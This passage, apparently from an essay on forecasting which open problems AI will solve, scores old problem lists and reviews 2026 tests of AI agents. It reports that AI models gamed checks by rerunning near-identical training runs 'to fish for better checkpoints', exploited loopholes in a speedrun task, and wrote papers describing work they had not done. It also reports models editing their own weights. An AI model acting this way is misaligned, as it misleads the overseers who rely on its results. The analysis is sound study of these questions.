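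*N*ᴀ × ln(1 ÷ 0.307) ≈ *N*ʙ × ln(1 ÷ 0.452), or 1.18 × *N*ᴀ ≈ 0.80 × *N*ʙ.

About 40.3% of the bursts therefore go to A. If the weights settled into a cycle, this share would be a ratio of whole numbers, such as two bursts in every five. Wang proved that the exact share is irrational, so the weights never settle into a cycle.

GPT-5.4 Pro needed 133 prompts and about 64 hours of response time. Wang estimates that its output would have cost about $1,250 at developer prices, not counting the other models. The first version needed 10³⁰ training examples to start from equal weights, and later conversations with newer models cut this to 2,500. A program verifies 16 finite parts of the proof in exact arithmetic, but Wang still had to check the rest of the argument and that the program tested the right statements.

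A forecaster could have seen in advance that the question was precise and that a single counterexample would settle it. But one success can't show how much these features raise the chance of a solution. Wang describes a problem that was solved, and a fair test must also include the SolveAll problems where people tried the same approach and failed.

### Which solved problems AI agents can solve again

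Yao and colleagues ran a broader test using mathematics problems they had collected. They gave seven AI agents 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026 and ten that were still open. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to submit a full proof in Lean.

Without web access, each agent solved between zero and three of the 40 problems that people had already solved. Some gave up within minutes, so the researchers repeated the test and kept telling the agents to continue. The best agent, GPT-6.1-sol, then solved seven. With live web access, the best result was 27, but 167 of the 181 successes across all agents came after the agent had opened a page with the published solution.

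Without live web access, agents succeeded 53 times, including in a version of the test where they could search only older material. Of those successes, 44 were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems that the researchers rated most important, and only once. A finite object that a computer could check settled that problem. These results suggest that forecasters should look for problems with short answers that are easy to check.

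An easily checked answer alone was not enough for agents to solve a problem. For eight of the ten open problems, a single finite object could settle the question in one direction, but no agent solved any of the ten unless a solution was already online. Of the 90 problems in the wider collection that were open, 38 are of this kind. They would make a good test for forecasters, who could predict now that researchers will solve a larger share of these 38 than of the other 52.

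The agents did poorly on the test even though AI solved a lot of mathematics in 2026. According to the published material, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 recently solved problems in the full collection. The share rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 from July to September. These figures are consistent with the test results because they include only solved problems, some of which may have taken many attempts or a stronger model. The AdaBoost question, for example, took far more than three hours to solve, so it would have counted as a failure under the test's rules.

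### Problems that need experiments

MICDE divides scientific problems by what they need to be solved. Some need only reasoning, because the answer is already implicit in existing theory and data. Others need computation, usually a search through many possibilities using a model that scientists already trust. The Atlas leaves out the rest, which need new measurements. To be included, a problem must have a clear question, a known form of answer and a way to verify it. MICDE expects most near-term results from AI to come from reasoning and computation problems.

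The table applies this division to five problems in machine learning. The assignments are a matter of judgement.

| Problem | What is mainly missing | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether linear models can learn whatever well-behaved networks can | Reasoning | Check a proof or counterexample |
| Training a small image classifier faster | Computation | Repeat a run that lasts seconds |
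| Learning to use an unfamiliar database | Computation | Run the benchmark |
| Preventing forgetting in the largest models | Computation and measurement | Train large models and compare them on many tasks |
| Common sense | An agreed way to measure it | Disputed |

Deep learning doesn't fit neatly into the division between computation and experiment, because a training run is both. A method that works on a small network may fail on a large one. An engineer with a trusted model of a material can search through designs on a computer, but nobody has an equally reliable model for predicting how a large network will turn out without training it.

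*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make progress on a problem of this kind. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. They had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper.

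On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and with the same training time it achieved only 15% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exploited the check by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a practice Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Resubmitting a wrong proof to a proof checker, by contrast, does not make it more likely to pass. A forecaster estimating how hard it is to check a result in deep learning therefore has to include the work of ruling out luck.

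Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. This was a single task with one attempt described for each model, so the percentages are a rough indication at best.

Fable did much better on a task with a quick and clear measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on a standard set of images as fast as possible, using one graphics processor. Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art time, although according to the title it also exploited loopholes in the task. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI system produced a version of one graphics processor program that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions.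 The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, however, people came up with deeper ideas, such as Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights that cut training time by 21%.

Easy measurement doesn't guarantee rapid progress. The seven series in which METR found no clear acceleration by August include data compression, the chess program Stockfish and solvers for planning problems, all of which can be scored automatically. Programmers have worked on some of these tasks for decades, so they may have already made the easy improvements.

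Progress inside AI companies may be faster than public records suggest. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, so it can't show whether harder-to-measure abilities are improving as quickly.

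AI still does badly on its own at work that needs expert judgement. In a Carnegie Mellon University test reported by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and about 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, but human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the grading was uncertain.

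A ranking based on today's obstacles may not last. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that once agents have enough creativity and judgement, progress may be slowed by other limits, such as computing power or the need to collect real-world data. It adds that some bottlenecks become visible only after researchers have removed earlier ones. For now, the evidence favours ranking the theoretical questions and the tasks with quick, reliable scores ahead of abstraction and common sense.

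### How lists change what they predict

Publishing a list can change the order in which researchers solve its problems. MICDE modelled its Atlas on the Erdős problems because a good public list gives people a common target. The online database of those problems had 1,217 entries in July 2026, 555 of them marked as solved. SolveAll had the same effect on a smaller scale when it led Wang to the AdaBoost question.

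Publishing a forecast can make it more likely to come true. If problem A has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and problem B has a rate of 0.1, A has a two in three chance of being solved first. If publishing that forecast attracts enough extra work on A to double its rate, the chance rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. The forecaster would then look more accurate than the original evidence justified.

Naming an open problem may speed up work on it, which is a concern when the problem is an ability that could make AI more dangerous. Cremer and Whittlestone warn of this risk for key milestones, which they call canaries. They advise anyone who identifies a canary to consider the risks of progress on it and to discuss those risks with the researchers doing the work. But a warning is useful only if enough people hear it, and some of them may respond by working on the problem.

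Listing a problem probably speeds up its solution more when the problem is easy to attempt and check. Anyone with a subscription to an AI model can try a listed conjecture. Adding a famous, expensive problem to another list is unlikely to make much difference. Researchers already knew about continual learning when Cremer and Whittlestone named it as a milestone in 2020, and it was still open six years later.

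Mathematicians now worry that people will stop publishing problems. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they could become scarce. A rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop, so researchers have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves.

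In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) describes colleagues who no longer plan to post their papers online before publication, and trainees who rush papers out for fear that others will carry out their strategies first. Auffinger now advises students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one mathematician's observations, not survey results. Auffinger cites genetics as a field that deliberately changed such incentives. The Human Genome Project called for the rapid release of data, and a later agreement tried to ensure that the people who produced the data got credit.

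If secrecy spreads, public lists will become less useful for forecasting. They would contain more of the problems AI has already failed to solve and fewer of those researchers consider promising. More solutions would also come as a surprise, because only a small group would have known the question existed. A forecaster who saw fewer new problems each year might conclude that the field was running out of questions, when researchers had only stopped sharing them.

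## How earlier lists have fared

Some lists of open problems are now old enough to check against later results, including a set of questions about machine learning from 2006, the limitations that Cremer's interviewees named in 2019 and early 2020, and a set of tasks for which experts predicted dates in 2016. Most of the successes have been in language, coding and mathematics, while learning from experience and physical tasks have lagged.

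### A scoring rule

People who score an old list already know what happened, so they should fix their rule before they look at the items. Otherwise they can easily call an item solved because a famous system came close, or open because that system still makes silly mistakes. A simple rule has four verdicts, each of which needs dated evidence:

- solved: a system or a proof does what the item's wording asks
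- partly solved: it does so for only some of the cases that the wording covers
- open: current systems mostly fail
- not testable: researchers have no agreed test for the item

Where the wording sets no standard, the scorer can compare systems with average adults, as Cremer asked the interviewees to do.

An unsolved problem may no longer matter, either because it turned out to be irrelevant to the goal or because developers have met the same need in another way. For example, a model that can't store a new fact in its weights can look it up in a file. A forecaster who counts this workaround as a solution may wrongly expect progress on everything else that depends on learning.

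### Mitchell's nine questions

In 2006 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed nine open problems in machine learning. Gavin Leech, who later led the paper on ten hard problems, scored them in *Four of Mitchell's open problems are closed* (January 1, 2025). Leech counted a problem as solved if the field had gone from having no working system to having practical ones. Leech gave brief reasons, mostly references, which the last column summarises.

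| Mitchell's question, shortened | Leech's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can unlabelled data help supervised learning? | Solved | Language models that learn from raw text (2013–2019) |
| How can learning one task help with related tasks? | Solved | Models trained once and then adapted to many tasks (2018–2020) |
| How do learning algorithms relate, and which should be used when? | Some progress | One design, the transformer, now dominates |
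| What is the best strategy for learners that collect their own training data? | Minor progress | Methods for picking the most useful examples (2016–2022) |
| To what degree can we have both privacy and the benefits of data mining? | Solved | Training on users' data without gathering it in one place, with noise to hide individuals (2016–2024) |
| Can we build never-ending learners? | Unsolved | Reviews of continual learning (2019–2024) |
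| Can machine learning help explain human learning? | Minor progress | Work on links with neuroscience and biology (2014–2024) |
| Can we design programming languages with machine learning built in? | Some progress | Languages such as Pyro (2020) |
| Will computer perception merge with machine learning? | Solved | Models for images and speech (2021–2022) |

Because the standard is loose, the total could reasonably be three, four or five out of nine. Mitchell asked *to what degree* privacy and data mining are compatible, and building a practical system doesn't establish that, so a stricter scorer would call the question partly solved. But Pyro is a practical system, so the question about programming languages could count as solved under Leech's own standard.

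These totals give a rough base rate for machine learning, which is otherwise hard to find. If four of nine problems fell in about 18.5 years and the hazard rate was constant, the half-life *h* satisfies

5/9 = 2^(−18.5/*h*), so *h* = 18.5 ÷ log₂(9/5), or about 22 years.

With three solved problems the half-life is about 32 years, and with five it is about 16. All of these estimates are much shorter than the half-life of about a century for remembered mathematical conjectures, but nine problems are a tiny sample, and they weren't independent. Leech cites the language models BERT and GPT-2 as reasons for the first two verdicts, and the models for images and speech use the same transformer design. One line of research therefore contributed to at least three of the four solutions.

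Work since January 2025 would change at most one or two of the verdicts. The most likely to change is the one on learners that collect their own training data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those. This is now central to how companies build leading models, so "minor progress" is too low. But the question asks which strategy is best, and nobody has shown that. The never-ending learner remains unsolved.

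Leech treats the question of how to choose between algorithms as "somewhat obviated" by the transformer. This is an example of a bypass, because researchers still lack a full account of how learning algorithms relate to one another but many no longer need one to choose a design.

### Twelve milestones from Cremer's interviews

The table gives verdicts, as of early December 2026, on 12 of the 34 milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone drew from the interviews. These verdicts are judgements, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

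| Milestone | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Solved | GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing in 2025 |
| Reading comprehension | Solved | The same test |
| Mathematical reasoning | Solved | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Visual question answering | Partly solved | Practical systems by January 2025, but slow progress at operating computers in 2026 |
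| Causal reasoning | Partly solved | An expert panel saw significant gaps in 2025; a model found and fixed a fault in another model in November 2026 |
| Reinterpretation (revising some beliefs without retraining from scratch) | Partly solved | Methods differed widely at updating changed facts in July 2026 |
| Flexible memory | Partly solved, largely by a bypass | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025; developers now keep notes outside the model |
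| Interpretability | Partly solved | Successful repairs to small models in November 2026, but no full understanding of large ones |
| Efficient learning | Open | Training still took up to a million times as much data as a person needs in June 2026 |
| Continual learning | Open | A small model lost more than half of what it had learned from 20 facts in July 2026 |
| Metric identification | Open | Leading models exploited the scores they were given in October 2026 |
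| Conscious perception | Not testable | No agreed test for machines |

The verdict on mathematical reasoning is the most secure. Cremer and Whittlestone defined this milestone as developing, identifying and searching for proofs and following logical deductions, and the results of 2026 far exceed what an average adult can do. The two language verdicts rely on Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, which gives reading and writing a single score. That score is better evidence for grammar than for following the relations between characters in a long story, which the reading milestone also includes.

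The verdict on visual question answering may be too harsh. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that models may have been slow to learn to operate websites and programs partly because they have seen far less good visual material than text. But it puts more weight on a lack of practice, which has nothing to do with vision. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a piece of software, whereas a shop's website will detect and block them. An agent could therefore be poor at using websites and still be able to answer questions about images.

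Causal reasoning is also hard to score because "detecting and generalising from causal relations" sets no threshold for success. Finding the cause of a fault surely requires some causal reasoning, but less if the model was trained on descriptions of similar faults.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested reinterpretation on monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The models had to learn facts that had changed between snapshots while keeping those that hadn't. Reinforcement learning handled the updates best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Methods in which a model learns from an earlier version of itself were stable but had trouble discarding outdated facts, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing".

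#### Continual learning and memory

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested continual learning in about its simplest form. They taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a small model. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that required it to state the facts or use them, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

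When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model ended up answering 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. In a separate experiment, varied training on later facts raised retention of an old fact by about 38 percentage points. Varied training on the old fact itself made no clear difference.

The training still had some effect even where the model failed. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts about which the model could no longer answer any questions, and measured how likely it was to produce a sentence stating each fact. After training with repeated statements, a median of 69% of the original increase in likelihood remained.

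Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, also found that much apparent forgetting is recoverable. They divide a model into a backbone, which turns text into an internal representation, and a head, which turns that representation into an answer. After a series of tasks, a model's answers often made it seem to have badly forgotten the early ones. But when the researchers froze the backbone and trained a new classifier on top of it, performance on the old tasks recovered almost completely. A third measure, how well the backbone still separated categories without a classifier, showed moderate damage.

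In another experiment, they retrained only the head. For methods that replay old data or imitate earlier versions of the model, this closed 96–99% of the accuracy gap to a model trained on all the tasks at once. For example, if accuracy is 50% before retraining and the jointly trained model reaches 90%, closing 96% of the gap raises accuracy to 88.4%. For plain training on one task after another, retraining the head closed about three quarters of the gap.

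The continual learning milestone is the ability to keep learning as new data arrive. A system that needs its head retrained before it can use old knowledge doesn't yet have that ability, though a scorer who looked only at the backbone might call the problem partly solved. It isn't clear that scale will help. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which forgetting during further training got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights.

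At least one prominent forecast about continual learning looks too optimistic. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected it to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still described models as lacking basic learning abilities they would need for many jobs (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). A company could have an unpublished solution, but the public evidence doesn't include one.

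Developers have worked around part of the problem. O'Neill and colleagues found that the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly, under more lenient marking, when the prompt included the relevant fact. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes software that picks material from large databases of text files and gives it to the model when needed, but calls many of these systems "janky". One memory system led a model to connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

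This gives flexible memory a better score than continual learning, since a file can do part of the storing and retrieving that flexible memory requires. A file works best as a substitute when the necessary knowledge is easy to write down. It is less obvious how a file could give a model the kind of skill a person gains from a year of practice.

#### Learning from less data

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, for 16 hours a day, encounters roughly 210 million words by age 18. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses nearly the same estimate and compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train leading models. The models' total is at least 50,000 times as large. The comparison leaves out everything besides words that a child sees, hears and touches, so it probably overstates the difference.

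Optimists can accept the figures and deny that they matter. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents their argument that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so the important measure is how quickly a model learns *within* a conversation, which has improved. If they are right, efficient learning will eventually belong among the problems that turned out not to matter. This is plausible for tasks with abundant data or an automatic checker, but less so for rare problems with little data.

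#### Interpretability and metrics

The interpretability milestone is about what people understand, but AI systems produced some of the most striking recent results. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes experiments in which GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights that the network played the video game Pong, and repaired a known fault in a small language model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the language model's weights, and that the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

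The Rio Times also reports an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably got its ability from training on earlier experiments by people. The models it repaired were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, and researchers are still far from fully understanding leading models. If people rely on such repairs without understanding them, they will have bypassed the milestone.

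Metric identification remains an open problem because leading models still exploit flaws in the measures of success they are given. In Epoch AI's test, both models did this by repeating training runs until they got lucky. Better models may make this harder to solve, because they find loopholes that weaker ones would miss. Companies have partly avoided the problem by concentrating on tasks with reliable checks, but *Coasean economics of agent swarms* finds that efforts to extend the benefits to other tasks have had little success so far. The paper also rates models below interns on some matters of judgement, even in software engineering.

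### Whether Cremer's list went out of date

Soon after Cremer's paper appeared in 2021, the essayist Gwern pointed out in an online discussion that its interviews predated the image systems CLIP and DALL-E, as well as GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced many people of the value of scale. Gwern found some of the optimists' remarks "endearingly obsolete" because they mentioned techniques that had since gone out of fashion. Gwern suggested that the pessimists' remarks still sounded current only because pessimists would go on saying the same things "even more loudly and angrily".

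Cremer replied that the paper was meant to help readers engage with the position they didn't hold, and should leave a careful reader less certain. Cremer also said a year's progress could not make the analysis irrelevant or clearly favour one side, because both sides relied partly on views that nobody could yet test. Cremer added that the experts had been neither loud nor angry.

In 2023, another reader remarked that AI had already "smashed through" most of the alleged barriers, and gave grammar as an example. The reader was right about grammar, but "most" is still hard to justify more than three years later. Of the 12 milestones in the table, three are solved and five are partly solved, so the remark would be fair only if partial solutions counted.

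A solved item also doesn't show that the expert who named it was wrong. Cremer reports that the interviewees knew researchers were already working on many of these problems, but considered them insufficiently solved at the time. An expert who said in 2019 that networks couldn't handle grammar well enough may have been right then. Only an expert who expected deep learning *never* to manage it was wrong, and the list doesn't show which experts expected that. Cremer's warning against using the list for more than a few years ahead was sensible, since several of its 40 entries were no longer current obstacles by 2026.

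### Dates from 2016

The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey are easier to score because the experts gave dates. Levermore (2023) checked them in February of that year and judged that AI had achieved ten. The experts' probabilities implied about nine by then. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander estimated the year in which AI first achieved each task. He and Levermore disagree only on the high-school history essay, which Alexander counts as achieved and Levermore does not.

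The table compares the experts' median dates with the outcomes for seven of the tasks. The years of achievement up to 2023 are Alexander's.

| Task, shortened | Median date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not achieved by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | Apparently not achieved by November 2026 |
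| Write a history essay that would get a high grade | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | Largely achieved by 2026 |

The forecast for theorems was about 40 years too late, although AI Impacts worded the task to include coming up with the theorems, and the famous AI proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had posed. The experts also expected AI to take until 2051 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, but an AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can almost certainly do that already.

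The entry on laundry relies on a forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. This implies that they couldn't yet do so when the debate was published, about five years after the experts' median date.

Levermore summarised the experts' accuracy with a Brier score, the average of

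(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29.

The experts were good at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve, but only slightly better than a uniform guess at predicting which ones. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes out of 32, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method may understate the experts' skill, because it rounds most of their probabilities down, and shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks would have given a much worse score (0.31). Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than expected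 at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

The experts' dates are also less informative than they seem. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including writing Python code, composing a Top 40 song and racing the fastest runners over five kilometres. Experts may often have said ten years to mean only that a task was hard but not impossible.

A second survey supports this suspicion. Alexander reports that when AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the experts predicted. The experts had given less than a 10% chance that eight of these would be achieved so early. AI had already achieved several tasks before the survey, including poker, for which the median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT achieved five others about three months after the survey, though the experts had predicted they would take four to ten years.

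Alexander's explanation is that people give a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have stayed the same if experts had learned nothing new and kept to their original dates, but would have become six years later if experts had always given the same wait. The median change was three years. On this account, the 2016 experts were partly lucky, because they would have given the same waits in any year and those waits happened to be about right in 2016.

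The forecasts also depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the year. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. Levermore could score only the first version, and the experts might have looked more pessimistic on the second.

### What the record supports

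Overall, optimists about deep learning have been more accurate than pessimists. The interviewee who thought it wasn't "going anywhere" was wrong, and deep learning systems gained several abilities that pessimists thought would need new insights, such as grammar, without an obvious new theory of intelligence. None of the milestones in the table has turned out to be impossible for deep learning. In mathematics, even the experts' median forecast date was decades too late.

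Scale alone may not have been enough. Today's systems also depend on reinforcement learning, programs that check their outputs, and external memory, which a pessimist could count as some of the missing ideas. The pessimists' complaint about data also still holds, because models need enormous amounts of it.

Optimists have sometimes been wrong about what a milestone would mean. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls that three years earlier he asked Sanderson, a mathematics educator, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be a general intelligence. Sanderson correctly expected it to be one more benchmark. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) nevertheless takes the later progress in mathematics as a reason to expect AI to match the best AI researchers soon, because much of their work can also be checked. That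 argument depends on how well success in one field carries over to another, which the old lists can't show.

A list of limitations is biased against pessimists. Every item is unsolved when the list is written, so any change in status favors the optimists. The list also omits limitations that researchers discover later. A fairer comparison would count those, along with abilities that optimists promised but AI systems never gained.

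Scoring forecasts too early has a similar effect. In 2023, a task with a median date of 2026 could count as early or undecided, but not as late. Six of the 15 tasks with that date had been achieved by then and counted as early. Nobody could tell whether the experts had been too optimistic about the other nine until 2026 was over.

The result depends heavily on which items are scored. Of the problems in Cremer's interviews, grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning would all count as solved, while efficient learning, continual learning and metric identification would all count as unsolved. The 12 in the table give a result between these extremes, but they are not a random sample of the 34. Mitchell's list isn't a random choice either. Leech notes that researchers rarely write such lists, and those that people still discuss 19 years later may be the ones with the most interesting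 results.

Hindsight can also change what an item seems to mean. Mitchell asked whether computer perception would merge with machine learning, and Leech interprets this as a question about systems that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images. That reading is natural in 2025, when such systems are common. A reader in 2006 might have thought the question was whether learned programs would replace hand-built ones for recognising objects. Under that reading, the item would count as solved earlier and for a different reason. To reduce this problem, someone who doesn't know the results could write the criterion for each item, using only the original document, before a second person looks up the evidence.
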